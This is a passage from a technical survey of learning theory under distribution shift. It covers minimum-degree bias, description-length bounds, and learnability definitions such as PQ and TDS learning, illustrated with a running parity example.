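The rule depends more on the architecture than its proof for random features might suggest. With the activation function $\sigma(z)=z^2$, single bits have no advantage over products of two bits. ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, only partly favours low degrees. Abbe and colleagues trained a random features model with ReLU on $x_0x_1x_2+x_0x_3x_4x_5$ with $x_0$ frozen at 1. The model replaced the first product with $x_1x_2$, as expected, but split the second evenly between $x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_0x_3x_4x_5$. Ordinary multi-layer networks also keep some of the higher-degree terms, and large learning rates can increase that share.

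Extra bits that don't affect the label also influence which function a Transformer learns. A Transformer that learns the product of four bits with one of them frozen almost recovers the true function when the string contains only those four bits. The weight on the full product falls rapidly once the string is even slightly longer. Abbe and colleagues regard such results as boundary cases. They put an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on logical AND in the same group, because every bit was relevant there and Transformers did not learn the minimum-degree interpolator.

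Restricting attention can also break the rule. Language models usually have a *causal mask*, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues added such a mask, removed the position embeddings (the vectors that mark each bit's place in the string), and trained on a product of two bits out of 16 with one of the two frozen. For most placements of the two bits, $\alpha$ stayed close to 0. When the product used the first two bits and the first was frozen, $\alpha$ averaged 0.55. On withheld strings, where the frozen bit is −1, the output is $1-2\alpha$ times the free bit, but it should be −1 times the free bit. At $\alpha = 0.55$, the output has the correct sign but is only a tenth of the correct size. With the position embeddings restored, $\alpha$ fell to 0.17 for this placement.

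*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) studies inputs that can take more than two values. Its simplest counterexample has the constant target 1 and a coordinate $x_1$ that is always 1 in training. The constant function fits and has degree 0, but a random features model with activation $(1+z)^2$ converges to $\tfrac25x_1+\tfrac35$. In a simulation with 15 coordinates and 1,024 units, the coefficient of $x_1$ was 0.374 and the constant term was 0.624. A sigmoid activation gave 0.007 and 0.992, which is nearly the constant function 1.

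Pushkin and colleagues do recover the rule under special conditions. It holds for random features whose weights shrink to zero while the dimension stays fixed, provided the activation is a polynomial with no missing terms. It also holds when the input values are encoded as complex roots of unity, the simplest case being bits coded as +1 and −1.

For a Transformer on the values −1, 0 and 1 they report a more surprising outcome. The target was $x_1x_2$, and at least one of the two factors was 1 in every training input. The minimum-degree interpolator is again $x_1+x_2-1$. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ the Transformer settled close to

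$$\tfrac12\big((1-x_1^2)(1-x_2^2)+(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\big)-1,$$

a polynomial of degree 4. It looks complicated, but on all nine combinations of values it equals the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is a very simple function, only not a simple polynomial. It is also closer to the target, with an average squared error of 1.5 on the four unseen combinations against 6.25 for the minimum-degree interpolator. Degree seems to be one of several possible measures of simplicity, and for Transformers nobody has worked out the right one.

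### From low to high dimension

Fixing several coordinates at once during training models problems that are larger at test time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, let the first $N_0$ bits of a string vary in training and fix the rest at 1, then test on strings where all $N$ bits vary. When adding two numbers, for example, each extra digit is an extra dimension, and training on three-digit sums gives the learner no information about how the fourth digit affects the result.

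Their no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise. Take two functions $c_1$ and $c_2$ that agree on all training inputs, and let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of all functions that agree with them there. For the 0-1 loss and any test distribution $D$ on the larger space,

$$\sum_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(c_1(x),f(x))\big]=\sum_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(c_2(x),f(x))\big].$$

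Any two answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ that a learner might return are equally good on average over the possible targets $f$, as with the copied strings.

A minimum-degree learner does badly on every target that depends on a new coordinate, meaning a bit $x_j$ that is frozen at 1 in training. Removing $x_j$ from a product lowers the product's degree without changing the function's value on any training input, so the minimum-degree interpolator contains no frozen bits. It must therefore differ on some input from any target that depends on one. The example with $x_1x_2$ and a frozen $x_2$ is the smallest instance, with $N_0=1$ and $N=2$.

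As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose building knowledge about the target into the architecture, so that the learner treats functions of the new coordinates as simple too. One way is to project the input onto chosen directions before passing it to the network. Suppose the target is $x_1+x_2$, with $x_2$ frozen at 1 during training, and a linear model receives only the sum of the two bits and outputs $a+b(x_1+x_2)$. The training inputs have sums 0 and 2 with labels 0 and 2, so $a=0$ and $b=1$, and the model is correct on the whole square. However, it can no longer represent $x_1$ alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any projection or position encoding that helps generalisation in this way may also reduce the range of functions a model can express.

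The same idea applies to position encodings in a simplified form of attention. The output is a weighted sum of the bits up to position $n$, the last position that holds a −1, and the weight $A_{i,n}$ on bit $i$ depends only on $i$ and $n$. With *absolute* position embeddings, each position has its own learned vector, and the weights come from products of these vectors. When training starts from very small values, the weight between two positions whose bits never vary in training ends up at zero, so the model cannot learn a target that uses that weight. This resembles what happens to the orthogonal weights in linear regression.

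With *relative* position embeddings, the weight depends only on the distance $n-i$, so a weight learned at the start of the string also applies further along. Chen and colleagues prove that such a model generalises to the longer strings if and only if every distance the target uses appears in training. For example, a model trained on strings of up to five positions learns the weights for distances 0 to 4. If the target also uses distance 7, the model will fail to generalise.

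In a real task such as adding 1+1234, the digits that belong together are not a fixed distance apart. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an encoding that compares each digit's distance to markers such as the plus and equals signs. They tested it on copying strings, with lengths 1 to 5 in training and up to 10 in testing, and on addition, with four-digit numbers in training and five-digit numbers in testing. Transformers with standard relative encoding failed on the longer problems in both tasks, while those with the new encoding succeeded, though they needed 200,000 training steps to reach nearly perfect accuracy on addition.

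Writing out intermediate results, known as chain of thought, can help for a similar reason. According to Chen and colleagues, it gives each digit position an extra slot for its result without adding new positions, so the problem gets easier without getting larger. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a Transformer trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the final outcome. On chains of length 12, it trained only on examples with at most four reasoning steps but also solved examples that needed more.

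A few long examples in training can also be enough to change which function a learner settles on. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work where including a tiny fraction of long sequences greatly improved results on long problems. They explain that even a handful of long sequences rules out functions that ignore the later digits. Their theorem applies only when the training data contains no long sequences.

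### A bound from description length

*From SLT to AIT* (2025), an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, treats simplicity more generally. SLT is singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning with neural networks but assumes independent draws from one distribution. AIT is algorithmic information theory, which measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The essay extends a classical error bound from programs to networks, and the bound still holds when the inputs change.

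The learner in this bound is Bayesian and starts with a uniform prior over all parameter settings in some bounded region. A network with parameters $w$ assigns the label $y$ a probability $p_w(y\mid x)$ on input $x$. Before each label arrives, the learner predicts with the average of all networks, weighted by the probability each gave to the labels so far. Its loss on a label is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to that label, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of one bit.

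Over $m$ labels, the learner's total loss equals

$$-\log_2 \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^m p_w(y_i\mid x_i)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the initial uniform distribution. Now choose any network $w^*$ as a reference. Let $q_\varepsilon$ be the share of the parameter region in which the networks match the log-probabilities of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on *every possible input*. These networks alone contribute at least $q_\varepsilon\,2^{-m\varepsilon}\prod_i p_{w^*}(y_i\mid x_i)$ to the expectation. Taking logarithms gives

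$$\text{total loss of the learner}\ \le\ \text{total loss of } w^* \;+\; \log_2\frac1{q_\varepsilon} \;+\; m\varepsilon .$$

The middle term is the description length of $w^*$, the number of bits needed to pick out its function among the parameter settings. A function that many settings compute has a short description. The same is true of programs. If a function needs a program of only $K$ bits, that program can be padded to length $L$ with arbitrary unused bits, so at least $2^{L-K}$ of the $2^L$ programs of that length compute the function. A uniform starting distribution over programs therefore favours simple functions, by a factor of two for each bit saved.

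This derivation does not depend on where the inputs come from, so they could be photographs taken outdoors for a year and indoors afterwards. It works because networks must match $w^*$ on every input, not just on average over a training distribution. This requirement makes $q_\varepsilon$ smaller and the bound weaker. One can leave inputs that will never occur out of the requirement, which may shorten the description.

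However, the bound limits the *total* loss, and the learner can incur a large part of it right after a shift. For example, suppose all 2²⁰ parities on 20 bits start with equal weight, so that each has a description length of 20 bits, and the target is $x_1x_2x_3$. On copied strings, the learner loses 10 bits while narrowing the parities to the 1,024 that fit, and then predicts every copied string with certainty. If the inputs then become uniform, exactly half of the remaining parities give each answer on any string with a mismatched pair, so the learner does no better than chance. If it continues to receive correct labels, it loses another 10 bits over about a dozen strings, finds the target, and makes no more errors. Its total loss is 20 bits, the most the bound allows.

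If the labels stop when the shift happens, the learner stays at chance on every uncopied string. This is the usual situation for a model that is trained once and then deployed. The bound doesn't cover this case, because the total includes only inputs whose labels the learner later receives.

When a rival function is simpler than the target, the learner can do worse than chance. Suppose the rival fits all the training data and its description is 100 bits shorter than the target's. It starts with $2^{100}$ times the target's weight, and the training data don't change that ratio. The learner will almost certainly predict the wrong label wherever the two functions disagree. A single correct label from one of those points would rule out the rival. The learner's log loss on that label would be about 100 bits, which is within the bound on total loss set by the length of the target's description.

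It is unclear how far all this applies to networks trained by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner averages over every parameter setting that fits, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and the linear examples show how much the path can matter. It is also open whether a uniform distribution over network parameters favours the same functions as one over short programs. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that programs can predict about as well as any network, up to a term for the length of the architecture's description, but that the reverse is false for arbitrary architectures. Its definition of a network would include a family of polynomials, for example, which hardly behave like general programs. The essay also leaves open how to estimate the description length of a real network's function.

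### Simplicity by the learner's own measure

Whether a learner predicts unseen inputs correctly depends on whether the target is the simplest function that fits the training data. Learners measure simplicity differently, so the same target can rank first for one and far down for another. For gradient descent from zero on a linear model, the measure is the length of the weight vector, and the target is the shortest fit only if it lies entirely in the subspace spanned by the training inputs. For random features, the measure is mostly polynomial degree. A Bayesian learner favours the functions that occupy the largest share of its parameter space.

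Changing the measure can therefore turn failure into success without new data. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on the product of two bits, withholding one of the four combinations. Over five runs, the standard model scored 100% on the combinations it had seen and 0% on the withheld one, as the minimum-degree rule predicts. Adding a learnable attention mask that initially favours attention between the two relevant bits raised the score on the withheld combination to 100%. On a target made of cyclic products of three bits, the mask raised accuracy on unseen strings from 4% to 99%.

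How the preference was supplied also mattered. When Ma and colleagues wrote the same attention pattern into the initial values of the ordinary attention weights, the score for the two-bit product stayed at 0%, apparently because training soon overwrote the pattern. In both versions, they designed the pattern by hand from the known form of the target, so they supplied the extra information that the training strings lacked.

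Less specific knowledge can also help. For the circular sum of 15 products, Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when the bits of a random string were reordered. The Transformers' squared error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty covered all reorderings, but only rotations and reflections of the circle leave the true target unchanged. The Transformers recovered most of the missing product even though the penalty favoured more symmetry than the target has.

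Without such knowledge of the target, training performance indicates little about which measure a network uses. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in essentially different ways, so standard tests are not enough to establish that a widely deployed system is safe. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a Transformer predicted the positions of planets well, but when it extrapolated from a few examples of a new quantity, it did not favour functions of the physical state that Newton's laws use. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compares small language models that differ only in the mathematical function inside some of their attention layers. This choice made little difference on text like the training data but a large and uneven difference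 on other kinds of text.

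## Defining learnability when training and test distributions differ

Whether a function is learnable depends on the class of possible targets, the learner, the training distribution and the test distribution, so a complete claim has to name all four. For example, no learner that allows for all parities can reliably find $x_1x_2x_3$ from copied strings, but one that considers only parities of the first ten bits finds it easily. Both learners find it from uniform strings.

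Learnability has to be defined for a class of functions because any single function can be learned without data. An algorithm that always outputs $x_1x_2x_3$ has zero risk on that target under every test distribution, and a similar algorithm exists for any other function, however complicated. Medvedev and colleagues dismiss this kind of learnability as trivial and meaningless. A learnability claim is meaningful only if one learner must succeed on many targets without being given the target in advance.

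### Who chooses the training distribution

Medvedev and colleagues give a definition that keeps the two distributions apart. From here on, $D'$ is the training distribution and $D$ the test distribution, as in their paper. A learner $A$ receives a sample $S'$ of $m$ inputs from $D'$ with labels from the target $f$. For every positive $\varepsilon$, some sample size $m$ has to give

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim(D',f)^m}\big[R_D(A(S'))\big]\ \le\ \min_{h\in F}R_D(h)+\varepsilon .$$

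The minimum on the right is the lowest risk that any function in the class $F$ reaches on test inputs. It is zero when $f$ belongs to $F$.

In the copied-bits example, suppose the learner returns a parity that fits its sample and, where the data allow a choice, prefers bits 11 to 20 over bits 1 to 10. On copied strings it returns $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$. With $D'$ copied and $D$ uniform, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is $\varepsilon$, so the learner fails. If $D'$ is uniform instead, then with probability above 99.9% the target is the only parity that fits thirty examples. In that case the same learner recovers the target exactly and passes for every $D$.

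Learnability therefore depends heavily on who picks $D'$. If an adversary picks both distributions, almost nothing is learnable, because the adversary can restrict training to inputs on which two possible targets agree and then test on inputs on which they differ.

Medvedev and colleagues are interested in the opposite case, where someone picks $D'$ to help. They point out that their basic definition still lacks quantifiers over $A$ and $D'$, and they fill the gap in several ways. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", two of them are

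$$\text{target-dependent: } \exists A\;\forall D\;\forall f\;\exists D' \qquad\quad \text{class-dependent: } \exists A\;\forall D\;\exists D'\;\forall f .$$

In the target-dependent version, called f-PDS (for "positive distribution shift"), the training distribution $D'$ may be different for each target. In the class-dependent version, DS-PAC, $D'$ may depend on $D$ and $F$, but the same $D'$ must work for every target. Both versions fix the learner before $D'$, so its designer can tailor it to a particular $D'$ only if that $D'$ works for every test distribution.

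The target-dependent version is too permissive, because the choice of $D'$ can reveal the target. Suppose the target is a parity and $D'$ always produces the one string that has −1 at exactly the positions in the parity. For $x_1x_2x_3$, this string is three −1s followed by +1s. A learner that knows the convention can identify the target from a single input without using its label. Medvedev and colleagues use the same idea to prove that gradient descent can learn any function with a reasonably small Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates), provided the neural network is specially designed to decode the target from the inputs. They call this "cheating". Their main open question is whether some $D'$ would do the same for a standard network, which can't do this decoding.

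This trick is impossible with the class-dependent order. Every small circuit is learnable when the two quantifiers are in the other order, but with this one, small circuits as a class are not learnable in reasonable time, even if $D'$ is drawn at random from a family of distributions. Parities with noisy labels remain learnable because the same mixture of biased and uniform strings helps with all of them.

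The randomised class-dependent version is equivalent to an older form of learning with *membership queries*, where the learner asks for the labels of inputs it chooses. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a learner that must choose all its queries before seeing any labels can learn the same classes as one given examples from a randomly chosen $D'$, with a small increase in the number of examples. To replace the queries with random examples, let $D'$ be uniform over the list of queries and draw until every query has come up. For 1,000 queries, about 11,500 draws suffice with 99% probability.

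### The same distribution for training and testing

PAC learning assumes that the training and test distributions are the same ($D'=D$). The copied-bits learner always returns a parity that fits its sample, so it meets the distribution-free criterion for learning the class of parities.

Learning under one fixed distribution is a weaker requirement, because the learner only has to work for a $D$ that its designer knows in advance and can exploit. For example, an algorithm that ignores bits 1 to 10 can learn every parity on copied strings, since each parity equals some parity of bits 11 to 20 there. The same algorithm could never learn $x_1x_2x_3$ on uniform strings. Results showing that parities are learnable under different fixed distributions may therefore be unrelated.

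The difficulty also depends on the error the learner is required to reach. In *agnostic* learning, the labels need not follow any function in the class, and the learner's risk must be at most opt + $\varepsilon$, where opt is the lowest risk of any function in the class. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives an example with halfspaces, which are functions that label an input by the side of a plane it lies on. For normally distributed inputs with $d$ coordinates, any statistical query learner (one that sees only noisy averages over the data) needs time that grows like $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ to reach opt + $\varepsilon$. But polynomial time is enough to reach, for example, 1.1 opt + $\varepsilon$, which is only one percentage point higher if the best halfspace has an error of 10%.

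The *samplable PAC* model requires a learner to succeed only under distributions that a computer can feasibly produce, which is a middle ground between requiring success under every distribution and under just one. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton introduced the model in 1993, and Blanc, Koch and colleagues study it in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*. A distribution is samplable if some polynomial-size circuit turns uniformly random bits into draws from it. Blanc and colleagues argue that standard PAC learning is unfair to the learner, because the learner must be efficient while the distribution may take more than polynomial time to produce even one example. Collecting data from such a distribution is already infeasible.

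Blanc and colleagues' main theorem shows that restricting learning to samplable distributions can make a class much easier to learn. The usual measure of how many examples a class requires is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible labelling. They construct a class with exponential VC dimension, so standard PAC learning requires exponentially many examples, but a polynomial-time algorithm learns it under all samplable distributions.

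The construction starts from a set $H$ of strings that is exponentially large but *evasive*, meaning that a small circuit can output a limited number of strings in $H$ that are built into it, but almost never outputs any others. Most random sets of the right density have this property. The class consists of all functions that are 0 outside $H$ and arbitrary on $H$, so its VC dimension is the size of $H$. The successful learner memorises the labels it has seen and answers 0 everywhere else. It lacks the labels for nearly all of $H$, but no samplable test distribution can reveal much of what it lacks.

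The functions in this class are too complex for small circuits to compute. For a class of small circuits, Blanc and colleagues prove a similar separation only under two assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography relies on this assumption. The second is a new conjecture that some evasive set has an efficient membership test. Proving the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so it probably won't be proved soon.

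The copied-bits learner still passes when distributions must be samplable, because copied strings are easy to generate from ten random bits and the learner does well on them. Uniform strings are even easier to generate, so the restriction doesn't rule out the shift on which the learner fails. The model excludes some unrealistic distributions but still requires $D'=D$.

### A bound from unlabelled test data

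Suppose now that the distributions differ and nobody gets to choose them, but the learner can look at test inputs without their labels. This setting is known as *domain adaptation*. Ben-David and co-authors developed its classical error bound from 2006 onwards, and Stavropoulos states a modern form. For any learned function $h$,

$$R_D(h)\ \le\ R_{D'}(h)+\lambda+\mathrm{disc}_h(D',D),$$

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in F}\big(R_{D'}(f)+R_D(f)\big),\qquad \mathrm{disc}_h(D',D)=\max_{f\in F}\Big(\Pr_{D}[h\ne f]-\Pr_{D'}[h\ne f]\Big).$$

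The number $\lambda$ measures whether any one function in the class suits both distributions. The discrepancy measures how much more $h$ can disagree with a function in the class on test inputs than on training inputs. (It is a version of the discrepancy distance with one of the two functions held fixed.)

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the function that attains $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a test input, either $h$ disagrees with $f^*$ there or $f^*$ is wrong, so $R_D(h)\le\Pr_D[h\ne f^*]+R_D(f^*)$. By the definition of the discrepancy, $\Pr_D[h\ne f^*]\le\Pr_{D'}[h\ne f^*]+\mathrm{disc}_h$. On training inputs, $h$ and $f^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_{D'}[h\ne f^*]\le R_{D'}(h)+R_{D'}(f^*)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

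For the copied-bits learner and the class of all parities, the training risk is 0, and $\lambda$ is 0 because $x_1x_2x_3$ is right everywhere. The discrepancy is again 1/2, so the bound is 1/2, which equals the true risk. However, a learner that happened to return the correct rule, $x_1x_2x_3$, would get the same bound, because $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$ is in the class and so the discrepancy would still be 1/2. Its true risk would be 0, but one couldn't tell that from the data.

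Unlabelled test inputs are enough, in principle, to estimate the discrepancy but not $\lambda$. Flipping the true labels on every string that isn't copied would raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.499 without changing the learner's data. Stavropoulos points out that this also makes the popular strategy of reweighting the training data risky, because reweighting can reduce the discrepancy while raising $\lambda$ by an unknown amount.

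Stavropoulos also finds some slack in the classical bound. If the best function in the class has a training risk of opt, then choosing $h$ for its low training risk gives a guarantee of opt + $\lambda$ + discrepancy. The term opt turns out to be avoidable. The alternative is to judge $h$ by what Stavropoulos calls its *shift multiaccuracy error*,

$$\max_{f\in F}\Big(\Pr_{D}[h\ne f]-R_{D'}(f)\Big),$$

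which compares $h$ with every function in the class and demands close agreement only with those that do well in training. The test risk is at most this error plus $\lambda$. With identical distributions and an opt of 10%, $\lambda$ is 20%. The classical route then guarantees 30% and the new one about 20%, if a learner makes the multiaccuracy error small.

It can't do so on copied strings. On any string with a mismatched pair, exactly half of the 1,024 parities that fit the training data give each answer, so $h$ disagrees with half of them whatever it outputs. Its average disagreement with these parities on uniform strings is therefore at least 0.4995, and its disagreement with the worst of them is at least as large. These data can't provide a useful guarantee for any function, even the correct one.

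### Abstaining on single inputs

A learner that has to answer everywhere can't be safe against an arbitrary shift. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, therefore let it abstain. In *PQ learning*, named after their letters for the training and test distributions, the learner receives labelled inputs from $D'$ and unlabelled ones from $D$. It returns a function $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it is willing to answer. For every pair of distributions and every target in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, these must satisfy

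$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}[x\notin S]\;+\;\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in S\text{ and }h(x)\ne f(x)]\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

The formula counts errors on test inputs but rejections on *training* inputs. Limiting test rejections would be unreasonable because the test inputs may be nothing like the training inputs, in which case the learner should reject them all. But without some limit on rejections, the learner could meet the definition by never answering. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the rejection rate on $D$ exceeds the rate on $D'$ by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. For copied and uniform strings that distance is 0.999, so the learner may reject nearly everything.

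Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ in the usual way. It then searches the class for a function $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but often disagrees with it on the test inputs still in $S$. It removes from $S$ all inputs on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and repeats the search until it finds no such $c$.

On copied training strings and uniform test strings, $h$ is $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$. Possible choices of $c$ include $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}x_4x_{14}$, the second of which differs from $h$ wherever the fourth pair doesn't match. Each $c$ that Rejectron finds halves the set $S$. With a tolerance of 1% and large samples, it stops after six rounds, when $S$ contains 1/64 of all strings and no remaining parity can differ from $h$ on more than 0.8% of the test distribution. By then it has rejected 98.4% of the uniform strings and none of the copied ones. Rejectron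 has learned by the PQ definition, unlike the original copied-bits learner, which answers everywhere.

For parities, a learner can use an even simpler rule for abstaining. With bits coded as 0 and 1, the parity of a sum of strings modulo 2 is the sum of their parities. The training labels therefore determine the label of every string that is a sum of training strings, and of no others. A learner that answers only on those strings never makes a mistake under any test distribution. After $m$ examples, it abstains on a fresh training string with an average probability of at most $20/(m+1)$, so 2,000 examples bring that probability below 1%. When trained on copied data, it eventually answers on the 1,024 copied strings and no others.

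This learner doesn't need to see any test inputs, but parities are a special case. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that unlabelled test inputs are necessary in general. For example, the target might be 1 on some interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere, with all training labels equal to 0. The interval could then be in any small gap between training points. The learner can't reject every gap, because new inputs from the training distribution will fall into the gaps too. If it sees the test inputs, it can reject only the gaps that contain unusually many of them.

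The guarantee requires more data than ordinary learning. Constants and logarithmic factors aside, the error with $n$ examples and VC dimension $d$ falls like $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of $d/n$. For $d=20$, reaching an error of 1% takes 200,000 examples instead of 2,000, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that in general no algorithm can avoid this. The guarantee also weakens when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. If the best function has an error of up to $\eta$ on both distributions, no learner can guarantee rates of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$, so 1% becomes roughly 10%. The learner can also reject examples from some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data underrepresent a group, as with face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned faces, and recommend collecting more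 diverse data instead.

### Rejecting the test data as a whole

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the decision coarser. A *TDS learner* has the same data as a PQ learner, but it either rejects the entire test distribution or accepts it and returns a function for all inputs. With high probability, it has to meet two conditions:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the function's test risk is at most $\varepsilon$.
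- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The test distribution may differ from the training distribution in any way. All known ways of computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces, so Klivans and colleagues compare simple averages instead. Their learner estimates the average of every product of up to $k$ coordinates on the test inputs, and rejects if any average differs noticeably from its value in training. For example, it rejects when the training strings are copied and the test strings are uniform, because the average of $x_1x_{11}$ is 1 in training and 0 in testing.

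Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, refine this into a test of one particular learned function $h$. For functions on bits with values ±1, it works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled data.
2. Find a degree $k$ such that every $f$ in the class lies between two polynomials of degree at most $k$, with $p_{\text{down}}\le f\le p_{\text{up}}$ on *all* inputs and an average gap of at most $\varepsilon$ on training inputs.
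3. For every product of up to $k$ bits, estimate its average on the test inputs, and also the average of $h$ times the product.
4. Reject if any of these averages is too far from its training value. Otherwise accept and return $h$.

Why is this enough? For values ±1, the probability that $h$ and $f$ disagree is $\tfrac12(1-\mathbb{E}[hf])$, so the test has to make sure that $\mathbb{E}_D[hf]$ isn't too small. Because $f$ lies between the two polynomials,

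$$\mathbb{E}_D[hf]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_D[h\,p_{\text{up}}]-\mathbb{E}_D[p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}].$$

Both terms on the right are weighted sums of averages from step 3. If those averages match their training values, each term is close to its value in training, where the gap between the polynomials is small and $h$ agrees with the target. This holds for every $f$ in the class at once, so the learner doesn't have to know which one is the target.

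In the class of parities on at most three bits, each parity is itself a polynomial of degree at most 3, so it can serve as both $p_{\text{up}}$ and $p_{\text{down}}$ with no gap. On 20 bits there are 1,351 products to check. With $h=x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$, the average of $h$ times $x_1x_2x_3$ is 1 on copied strings and 0 on uniform ones, so the test rejects uniform test strings. If the test strings are also copied, all averages match and the test accepts. The copied-bits learner violates soundness on its own because it accepts everything, but adding this test makes it meet the TDS definition for copied training strings.

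The test can reject even when $h$ is right. If the training strings are uniform and the test strings copied, the learner finds $x_1x_2x_3$, which is right everywhere, but the test rejects because the average of $x_1x_{11}$ moves from 0 to 1. Completeness only requires acceptance when the training and test distributions are the same. In a stricter version, some learners by Chandrasekaran and colleagues are "universal", which means they must accept a whole family of well-behaved test distributions, including some far from the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) treats "tolerant" learners, which also have to accept small shifts.

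The running time grows like $d^k$ for $d$ bits, which is manageable for classes of low degree $k$, such as decision trees of moderate size when the training strings are uniform. But TDS learning can be much harder than PAC learning. A monotone function is one whose output never goes from 1 to 0 when an input bit goes from 0 to 1. PAC learning these functions on uniform strings takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ time, while Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner for them needs time exponential in $d$.

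### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* extends the approach to networks with real-valued outputs. It measures error by the root of the mean squared difference, and an accepted function has a test error of at most opt + $\lambda$ + $\varepsilon$. The method again assumes nothing about the test inputs, but it does need conditions on the training distribution:

- For the fastest results, the training inputs must be bounded and *hypercontractive*, which means roughly that no combination of the features used by the algorithm is nearly always small but occasionally enormous. This condition ensures that the test accepts when there is no shift.
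- Without a bound, the tails of the training distribution must fall off faster than exponentially in every direction.
- The labels in training and testing must be bounded, or at least have a limited moment of some order above 2.

Under the first condition, with bounded weights, the algorithm learns networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units in time polynomial in the dimension, the label bound and $1/\varepsilon$. For a single ReLU unit, the running time includes a factor exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. Deeper networks of Lipschitz units (whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input) are also learnable, but the running time rises steeply with depth.

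The algorithm draws reference inputs from both distributions and uses each input's similarities to them as its features. It fits a weighted sum of these features to the training labels. Then it takes fresh inputs from both distributions and finds the combination of features whose average square grows most from training to testing. If the growth exceeds a small margin, the algorithm rejects. In the copied strings example, with the bits themselves as features, the difference $x_1-x_{11}$ is always 0 in training, but its average square on uniform strings is 2. The ratio is infinite, so the algorithm rejects. The training data in the linear regression example left the weights undetermined in this kind of direction.

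In this theorem, networks are the target functions to be learned. The learned function comes from this regression on similarities, not from gradient descent on a network, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a network already trained in the usual way.

### The definitions side by side

The last column shows the outcome for the copied-bits learner when it is trained on copied strings. Where the definition allows a different test distribution, the test strings are drawn from the uniform distribution.

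| Definition | What it assumes | What it promises | Has the copied-bits learner learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free PAC | Same distribution for training and testing, otherwise arbitrary | Low risk on that distribution | Yes |
| One fixed distribution | Same distribution, known in advance | Low risk on that distribution | Yes, on copied strings |
| Samplable PAC | Same distribution, which a small circuit can generate | Low risk on that distribution | Yes |
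| Positive distribution shift | A training distribution chosen to suit the class or target | Low risk on the test distribution | No, though it would from uniform strings |
| Domain adaptation bound | Any two distributions, unlabelled test inputs | Test risk at most training risk + $\lambda$ + discrepancy | No, the bound is 1/2 |
| PQ learning | Any two distributions, unlabelled test inputs | Few errors where it answers, few rejections on training inputs | No, unless it abstains on nearly all uniform strings |
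| TDS learning | Any test distribution, unlabelled test inputs, often a well-behaved training distribution | Low test risk if it accepts, acceptance if nothing has changed | No, unless it rejects the uniform test |

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that PQ and TDS learning are equally hard when the training distribution is arbitrary, even though a PQ learner has to judge every input and a TDS learner gives a single verdict on the whole sample. Earlier work had shown how to turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner. The other direction starts with a TDS learner that rejects a sample of $m$ test inputs but would have accepted $m$ training inputs. If the training inputs are exchanged for test inputs one at a time, the probability of acceptance must drop at some step by at least $1/m$ of the total change.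 The learner's verdict at that step therefore gives a little information about whether a single input came from training or testing.

The algorithm amplifies this weak signal by repeatedly splitting the input space, and it ends with three kinds of region. In the first, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a function. The second contains almost only test inputs, and the PQ learner abstains there. The third is rarely reached by test inputs.

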